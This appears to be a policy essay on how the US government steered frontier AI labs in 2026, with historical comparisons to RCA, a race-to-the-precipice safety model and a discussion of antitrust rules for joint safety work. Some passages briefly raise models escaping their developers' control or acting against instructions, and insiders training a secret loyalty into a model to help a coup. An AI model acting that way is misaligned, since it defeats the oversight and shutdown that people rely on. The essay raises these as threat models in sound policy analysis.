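Cost is the main difficulty. Forethought projects that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and Buchanan and Collins report that the government has lost many of its AI experts. A public model would probably have to be smaller than the best private ones. It could still handle much routine government work and give officials an independent way to judge what the labs tell them, but the government would still need frontier models.

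The remaining argument for nationalization is that it could serve as a last resort. If one lab pulled far ahead and its rivals collapsed, customers could not switch, and neither a tax nor a small public stake would give anyone outside the company much control over it. State ownership would at least make elected officials responsible, but it would also give the technology to whoever controlled the government, which Forethought treats as a serious risk of any project run by the United States alone. If Congress wants to keep this option, it should decide in advance what would justify a takeover, how owners would be paid and which courts could review it.

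## How does the US government already steer private AI labs?

In June 2026 the US government influenced the release of models from two leading AI companies without owning a share in either. It used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market for nearly three weeks, and it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers at first. Officials took both steps while still writing the voluntary rules that President Trump had ordered at the start of the month. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms for military use. It lost military business as a result but remained one of the industry's leaders.

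### The June executive order

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A lab could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," which the lab and the government would choose together. Less than two weeks before signing the order, Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

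The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, who get the model before the public does. PBS described the period as up to a month before public release, but the order sets no limit on how long the partners-only stage may last, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The threshold depends only on a model's cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing a pathogen could fall outside the scheme, although it might be just as dangerous.

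The order has little legal force against a lab. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not have imposed licensing this way anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow it, and expected courts to block any attempt immediately. But officials soon delayed two releases by other means, so no court had to rule on licensing.

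### Two models off the market

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter," a notice that imposes an export license requirement on one company without a general rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The firm called export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented.

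Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. That night Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, probably because it had no quick way to separate American users from the rest.

The Commerce Department first authorized release to specific trusted partners. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required," in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it would restore access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* linked the decision to safeguards the company had added, though it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump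 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Export controls give the government legal power, and Congress has exempted most export decisions from the usual court review of agency action. But these controls are poorly suited to this problem because an American criminal can misuse a hacking model as easily as a foreign criminal can. A lab that checked its customers' citizenship might also be able to keep selling at home throughout an export ban.

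The Constitution may also limit this power. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle writes that it is unclear whether model weights are speech. If they are, courts would be suspicious of any rule that required a company to get official permission before publishing them. That argument would have helped Anthropic less in June, because the company sold access to Fable and Mythos without publishing their weights.

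### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The company also said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default," according to the risk intelligence firm RANE (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

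The government needs no legal basis to make a request, and OpenAI could have refused this one. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier served as an implicit threat. He is probably right, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its whole market overnight. But fear may not fully explain why OpenAI complied, since labs had limited early access to powerful models before. Anthropic, for example, had given Mythos to only a handful of partners when it announced the model in April.

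In July the administration also began deciding which companies could use new frontier models early, a choice the labs had previously made. CNBC reported this, citing two people familiar with the matter, in a story that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. That is accurate in the narrow sense that no law required OpenAI to wait, but the company delayed its general launch until officials agreed to it.

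Critics on the left and right, including the liberal Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describe the result as licensing. The Foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, and concluded from the GPT-5.6 request that it was not. The term fits what happened in June, but under a normal licensing system, applicants would also know what standard they had to meet.

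### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that allowed many national security uses but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

The dispute then moved quickly, according to an account of the later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026):

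- On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk."
- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

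The Pentagon was reasonably concerned that a supplier whose model is built into military systems might forbid a lawful use in the middle of an operation. It could have dealt with this by declining to renew the contract. The designation went further by also restricting defense contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of them was "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

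On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk that the law covered. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

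The two rulings are legally compatible because they concern different statutes, but they treat the facts very differently. The California judge found no meaningful threat, while the appeals court asked whether the department had enough support for its own conclusion. If other courts follow the appeals court's approach, a lab will have a hard time overturning such a designation.

Refusing hurt Anthropic, but the company could withstand it. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that the company was ahead of OpenAI, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. A smaller lab, or one that depended on military contracts, might have had to give in.

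The Pentagon could also do without Anthropic. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. Hooper lost that kind of alternative in radio once RCA took in Westinghouse. Competition between labs therefore helps a lab that refuses the government find other customers, but it also lets the government find another lab.

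### Is this soft nationalization?

In the "soft nationalization" account, the state gains control of AI companies through many partial measures, without needing to buy or seize them. The Cairo Review forecasts one version of this, in which labs stay private but face tighter controls, such as priority access for the state, mandatory reporting and licenses for computing power.

Much of this had happened in some form by December 2026. The labs were still private, and the June order offered the government early access to their models. The Commerce Department also required a license, but for models rather than computing power. Officials also helped decide who got new models first.

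The prediction about mandatory reporting had not come true. At the end of September, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

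The Pentagon dispute fits less well with the account that the government is gradually turning the leading labs into defense contractors, since a government doing that would hardly want to push one of the best labs out of its supply chain. The Pentagon treated Anthropic more the way a large customer treats an unreliable supplier. At the same time, the Commerce Department considered Anthropic's models too sensitive for foreigners to use. Both positions can be correct, but they look like separate departments reacting to separate problems.

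Control did not grow steadily either. Commerce dropped its license requirement after 18 days, while the government continued to help choose early users through the summer. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. That description seems to fit the events of 2026 better than a gradual takeover does.

The soft nationalization account is also hard to disprove, since almost any new contract, request or export rule can count as another partial measure. It would be more useful if it predicted which powers the government would keep after a scare had passed. The evidence so far is mixed on whether it can do this.

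### What outsiders can check

Accountability depends first on what the public can read. The June order is public, but the framework that departments wrote under it is not, although they finished it around 1 August. CBS News reported in September that it was still hidden (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner was still asking in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

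The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the records in August and sued on 1 September. The group argues that the government has disclosed neither the participating companies nor the scheme's legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

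The White House has withheld 30 records about its AI framework, totaling 60 pages, according to an index described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models." The government claims exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged government communications.

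Some secrecy is reasonable. If officials published the exact cyber tests, a lab could train its model to score just below the threshold, and hackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. But neither could gain much from knowing who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can object, so the government could publish those details and keep the tests classified.

The secrecy is also a problem for customers. Companies were eager to become trusted partners so they could use new models early, but in September they did not know how the program worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. A bank that gets a model weeks before its competitors could find and fix weaknesses in its software first. Those competitors have no published standard to meet and no clear office to complain to.

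Whether a lab can appeal depends on the method the government uses. Anthropic challenged its supply chain designations in court, winning once and losing once. The export letter would have been much harder for it to challenge, and OpenAI had nothing to appeal because it had agreed to a request. The speed of an appeal also matters. The 180 days in the Pentagon's removal order ended on 2 September, three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

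Nobody outside the government can tell whether it treated the two labs alike. Anthropic lost access to the whole market after its models were on sale, while OpenAI got a request before its launch and could keep some customers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the administration was hurting a company it disliked, and the finding of retaliation in California makes that suspicion harder to dismiss. Part of the difference has an innocent explanation, since officials could not ask Anthropic to delay a launch that had already happened. The request to OpenAI also suggests that officials had genuine security concerns. But the government never published the export letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted, so its reasons are hard to judge.

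### How 2026 compares with 1919

The Navy's pressure on General Electric and the interventions of 2026 both began with a fear that foreigners would get an important American technology. They differ most in legal power and in the number of companies involved.

| | Radio in 1919 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep alternators from the British-led Marconi companies | Keep powerful models from foreigners and hackers |
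| Legal power | None to stop the sale | Export licenses and purchasing law, but none behind the request to OpenAI |
| Pressure on companies | Possible trouble over patents, stations and government business | A ban on foreign users, exclusion from Pentagon work |
| What the government offered | Help in winning a monopoly | Agreement to a release |
| Companies involved | One favored company | Several competing labs |
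| Access for officials | An officer at board meetings | Early use of the models |
| Written terms | A draft contract that nobody signed | A public order and a secret framework |
| Court review | None of the Navy's pressure | Two rulings within seven months of the Pentagon's action |

The government was in a stronger position in 2026 than it had been with RCA. Hooper could only threaten to withdraw the Navy's cooperation, which it had never promised in a signed contract, while Lutnick could stop a product with one letter. Officials with early access to a model should also learn more than Bullard did at RCA's meetings, because they can test the technology themselves.

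The AI arrangement has done less damage to competition so far. Unlike the Navy, the administration has not chosen a single champion, and customers who lost Fable in June could turn to another lab. But control over early access could still favor large companies that already know the relevant officials.

Accountability is more likely now than in 1919, mainly because of the courts. No judge reviewed Bullard's appeal to General Electric's patriotism. But the public still cannot read the terms under which labs submit their models, just as it could not read the Navy's draft contract in 1919. It is also unclear again who is responsible. Owen Young complained that no department had authority over radio policy, and the June order divides the work among Treasury, the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Commerce and several White House offices.

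### A law in place of requests

Amodei proposed a statutory alternative in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five elements:

1. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the labs.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the labs with access similar to an employee's.
4. Speed limits would prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
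5. The government could slow the frontier as a whole, with the power to block risky training.

Amodei opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

The plan would correct several faults in the present system. Duties would be public and apply to every frontier lab. The power to block training would also cover dangers that export controls miss, including misuse by Americans and models that escape their developers' control. Like Bullard, embedded evaluators would depend on working relationships inside the company. RCA could make a major deal without Hooper knowing, but a lab would find it harder to hide a training run from someone who works beside the engineers. The evaluators would still need a regulator that could act on what they found.

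*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called it "regulatory capture," meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Amodei had acknowledged the accusation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that preceded the plan. Karpf, responding to that essay, asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all and objected to giving Amodei so much influence over the answer.

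The charge is most convincing for audits and evaluators. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and has the money to keep doing so, while a new competitor would face the full cost before it had much revenue. Congress could reduce this problem by applying the rules only above a high level of capability and by paying for some of the testing. But the largest labs would know the most about where to set that level.

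Capture is a weaker explanation for the speed limits, because the leading lab would probably reach a much stronger model first and have to wait first, which would give its rivals time to catch up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September plan, perhaps because they share Amodei's worries, or perhaps because they see that the rules would protect all the large companies from newcomers.

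The power to block training deserves more caution, whoever proposes it, because a president could use it against a lab that had refused a military contract. The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It considers two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts at such rules. Without those safeguards, a new law would give the next administration as much discretion as Lutnick had in June and a firmer legal basis for using it.

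## Would a single American-owned developer make frontier AI safer?

A single American-owned developer probably would not make frontier AI safer. The leading labs are already American companies, and if the government favored one of them, its American and Chinese rivals would keep racing. To get most of the hoped-for safety gains, the government would also have to ban everyone else from training frontier models. That would give a small group control of a very powerful technology, with no comparable lab to check its work. Separate labs could share much of their safety research instead, although antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree to slow down.

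### Is anything as scarce as the alternator?

No AI lab has the hold over its rivals that the alternator gave General Electric in 1919. The top three American labs were close together in November 2026. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but warned that its lead "could be fleeting," particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for expansion.

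Chinese developers of open-weight models are further behind, but anyone who has downloaded one of their models can keep using it whatever Washington does for an American champion.

| Scarce in radio in 1919 | Closest equivalent in AI | Who has it | How a rival can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternators | Advanced chips | A few chip companies, which rely heavily on factories in Taiwan | Buy or rent them |
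| High-power stations | Data centers | Cloud companies and several labs | Build or rent them |
| American Marconi's operators and managers | Researchers and engineers | Every leading lab | Hire them |
| Vacuum tube patents | Model weights | Each lab has its own | Train a model, download an open one, or steal one |

Chips are the closest match to alternators. But most labs depend on chips that other companies make, so adopting one lab would not give a government control of the supply. Export controls on chips address that supply more directly. A lab can even rent computing power from a competitor, as Anthropic does from xAI under a contract reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of the company's finances from public reports. Such a deal is much like the sale to Marconi that the Navy asked General Electric to refuse.

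The main barrier is money. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's stock-market filing listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Very few companies can commit that much.

Still, high costs do not have to leave room for only one company. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that if the revenue from advanced AI is more than double the cost of training it, a second project can enter and cover its costs. For example, if training cost each lab $100 billion and customers spent $250 billion in total, two labs could split the revenue and both make money.

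Owning a model's weights gives a lab no right to stop others from training a similar model. AT&T's patent, by contrast, let it stop any other company from selling a three-element tube, even if that company had worked out the design itself. Weights are also worth stealing, whereas the contents of a patent are already public. The government therefore has less reason than in 1919 to broker a deal over rights and more reason to worry about security.

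### How much of OpenAI do foreigners own?

OpenAI's largest known foreign shareholder is SoftBank, the Japanese investment company. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) announced three more payments of $10 billion each, which would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13 percent. SoftBank made the last payment on 1 October, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

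| Shareholder | Based in | Reported share of OpenAI | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | United States | 26.8% | An anonymous table |
| OpenAI Foundation | United States | 25.8% | A news report on a leaked table |
| SoftBank | Japan | About 13% | SoftBank |
| MGX, a state-backed AI investor | Abu Dhabi | 0.7% | An anonymous table |
| Other foreign investors | Various countries | Unknown | None |

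The figures for Microsoft and MGX come from *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous web page. The news site Parameter wrote that the leaked table circulating in April appeared to have been compiled from public information, so it may be an outsider's estimate. *Leaked Cap Table* lists SoftBank's stake as 11.73 percent, slightly below SoftBank's own figure, so the page's other numbers are probably approximate too.

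The two known foreign stakes in OpenAI total 13.7 percent, below the 20 percent limit in RCA's articles of incorporation. OpenAI would exceed that limit if other foreigners held more than 6.3 percent, or about $54 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In October, SoftBank and MGX were discussing another round of about $30 billion that could value OpenAI at more than $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026). Even if foreigners bought that entire round, the known foreign share would rise to only about 15.5 percent.

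Foreigners can have influence over a company even if they own less than 20 percent of it. British Marconi owned about 18 percent of American Marconi, and the Navy still treated American Marconi as British. A stake of that size gives the most influence when the other shareholders are scattered, as American Marconi's were. SoftBank is in a weaker position at OpenAI. Parameter reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the board, and Microsoft appears to own about twice as much stock as SoftBank.

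It is also unclear what rights SoftBank received with its investment. It bought preferred shares that will convert to ordinary shares if OpenAI goes public. When SoftBank completed an earlier investment at the end of 2025, it disclosed the amounts and its percentage stake but no other commercial terms, according to TechInformed. A contract could give even a small investor access to confidential information or a veto over certain decisions.

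Foreign holdings in Anthropic are harder to add up. Abu Dhabi created MGX to invest in AI, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports. MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. It also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had joined an earlier Anthropic round, according to EnterpriseAM. Under a 20 percent limit on each lab, a foreign state could still own part of three competitors while staying well below the limit in all of them.

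Owning shares in Anthropic, as in OpenAI, does not bring much control. Augment described a structure in which five trustees with no financial stake would ultimately elect most of the board.

### What an ownership limit would leave out

A limit on foreign shares can stop foreigners from outvoting American owners or using a large stake to win board seats. The limit should also cover voting rights and board seats themselves, because a contract can grant them separately from shares. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can already review small investments in sensitive technology companies if they bring board seats or access to private technical information. Such reviews seem better suited to the labs than a fixed percentage limit on foreign ownership.

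Foreign rivals can benefit from an American model without owning shares in its developer. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Spies can also steal a model's weights by breaking into a lab's computers or bribing an employee. Better computer security and staff checks would help prevent theft, and monitoring for suspicious customers would help prevent distillation.

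An ownership limit would not stop an American company from running its models in a data center abroad, where the local government could seize the machines or cut off their power. It also would not prevent misuse by Americans. If a model acted against its developer's instructions, the shareholders' nationality would make no difference. The developer would need good testing and monitoring, and a way to shut the model down.

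### Why a single project might be safer

The case for a single American-owned developer is stronger if it rests on reducing the number of labs rather than on American ownership. A lab that fears losing its lead may cut its safety tests short. If the United States had only one frontier project, no American competitor could take its customers while it ran more tests. The government could also concentrate its best security on one set of frontier model weights, and inspectors would have only one organization to learn about and monitor.

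An RCA-style champion would add little safety, because its rivals could keep training their own models. The government's support for the champion might even make rivals hurry, since falling behind would also make it harder for them to win government contracts. The safety argument therefore works only if the government merges the leading labs or stops all but one of them from training frontier models.

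### A simple model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The number of teams is n, and the rules are as follows:

- Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from an even spread between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
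- The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Enmity, e, is 0 when a team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, ability matters more than cutting corners, so a team gains less by taking risks.

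The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The simplest case is when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk of ε that its AI causes a disaster. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

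s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

If the winning team's safety level is s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. Adding teams raises that chance because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from lowering its own safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so the closest races are the most dangerous. This case looks most like the end of 2026, when published test scores let the leading labs see how close they were.

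The model can also show what a merger might do. Suppose three American and two Chinese labs are racing, and the American labs merge. The table applies the paper's formulas to this example, with μ set at 2.

| What each team knows | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Three teams, enmity 0.5 | Three teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% chance of disaster | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 44% | 25% | 50% |
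| Everyone's capability | 45% | 32% | 53% |

The merger makes the race much safer if enmity stays the same. But if it also raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, perhaps because China sees it as a hostile national project, disaster becomes more likely than it was with five teams. These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has measured μ or e for AI labs.

In this table, more information always means more danger, but when capability matters little and enmity is low, public information can be safer than private information. Having more teams can also be safer. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

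The model probably makes a single project look safer than it would be. It assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by working more slowly, but a real lab might work carefully and still miss a serious flaw. The model also includes no regulator and assumes that all teams are equally hostile to one another.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage mergers. But they also suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Labs could do some of this without merging.

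### Would China slow down?

Forethought doubts that combining the Western projects would calm the race with China. One argument that it could is that pooling all the computing power might give the United States a larger lead, which would make it easier to pause when its systems become dangerous.

China might respond to a single Western project by combining its own projects and trying harder to steal American weights. The Western project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing it might be politically difficult. Forethought's best guess is that the race would intensify, though it admits that China might lack the computing power to respond.

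The effect on theft is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on them. But it would be a more valuable target, so attackers might strike earlier and with more resources. If it grew large enough, it could have as many employees and buildings to protect as several separate labs. Forethought therefore thinks a single project would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China.

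The government could also provide or require strong security at several labs. This seems the better option unless the government could properly secure only one.

### Who would check the only lab?

Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. A competing lab has to sell good models or lose customers, while a single project could keep its best models for itself and the government. It would probably also work more closely with the president than any one of several competing labs would.

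In the worst case, having a single developer could make a coup easier. A leader who wants to seize power normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but advanced AI might do some of their work. Someone inside the project could secretly train its models to serve that leader, which Forethought calls a secret loyalty. Without a rival lab in the West, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover this, and nobody else there would have a comparable system to help them resist.

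Supporters can reply that the government could impose safeguards. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell them to the public, forbid the project to lobby or invest in media companies, and require it to publish its analyses of capabilities and risks. Forethought answers that a government can abandon these policies, and that they would be weakest once the project had become very powerful. Competing companies, by contrast, have to keep selling useful models to survive.

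Several labs would not guarantee protection either, because one might pull far ahead or a president might pressure all of them through contracts and licenses. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to accept outside oversight and sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader could also be required to sell other labs the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. These rules would limit its advantage, but selling weights to more companies would give thieves more places to steal them.

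A single developer's mistakes could also go unnoticed. Because amateurs and British Marconi were free to try short waves, RCA learned that its giant alternator station was becoming outdated. If the only frontier AI project relied on a faulty safety test, nobody else would have a frontier model on which to try a better test.

A good counterargument is that each lab is another chance for something to go wrong. If three labs each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14 percent. A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below that. But the labs use similar methods, so their risks are not fully independent, and the total for three labs would probably be lower than 14 percent. The single project's risk might also be higher than 5 percent without competitors looking for its mistakes.

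Inspectors would also lose a basis for comparison. Today, if one lab says a test is impractical, an inspector can ask whether another lab already runs it. With only one developer, the inspector would depend much more on that developer's word.

Forethought concludes that a single project would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power, but stresses that it is very unsure. It thinks how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. That is reasonable, but it also favors keeping several labs for now, because officials can usually merge companies later, while competition would be hard to rebuild after one project had taken over the staff, chips and weights.

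### Can separate labs share safety work?

The labs already cooperate to some extent. They share information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint evaluation of models, which Lawfare describes as the first of its kind. It covered only public models, possibly because the companies feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

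A consortium could build on this by developing common tests, sharing reports of dangerous behavior and letting members examine each other's models before release. The companies would still compete for customers, as SEMATECH's members did. This would keep the benefit of comparison between labs and might reduce the enmity in the race model. A consortium would not reduce the number of teams or places where someone could steal weights.

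#### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, as illegal without asking whether they had good effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason," weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

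Joint research and testing is probably the form of cooperation with the least antitrust risk. The Mercatus Center has asked the antitrust agencies to presume that genuine AI research ventures help competition if they stick to activities such as research, testing and validation. The lawyer Evan Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

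The labs still face some legal uncertainty about working together. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) no longer have general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion on their plans, but an answer often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some legal protection to research ventures that notify the government, but Just Security argues that AI safety work often moves too fast for the formal contracts involved. Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help labs decide how to work together on safety standards, according to the International Center for Law & Economics.

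An agreement to slow down is much riskier, because it would directly limit what the companies offer their customers. In June, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had raised. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development and that this could harm paying subscribers.

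*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. These remarks are awkward for the companies, but to win, the consumers have to prove an actual agreement. Companies can each say they favor a slower pace without having agreed to slow down.

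#### Should Congress grant an exemption?

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging," meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned their sincerity in seeking safety rules and antitrust exemptions together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Earlier in the year, senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

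In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse. Their suspicion is understandable, since a slowdown could protect the leading labs' profits as well as the public. But the companies could want to protect both, and a request that serves their interests might still address a real danger.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, so this is weak evidence of wider opinion, but their reasons are more useful. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. Another pointed to a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected professional engineers' defense that they had banned competitive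 bidding because it would lead to unsafe work. Labs that agreed to delay their models would therefore have trouble defending themselves on safety grounds alone.

Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing and shared research, but it would give much less protection to a slowdown. An encouraging remark from the attorney general doesn't protect companies, as General Electric and AT&T found. A written opinion from the Justice Department would be safer, but customers could still sue. If Congress instead let a regulator order the same delay at every frontier lab, the companies would not need an agreement with each other.
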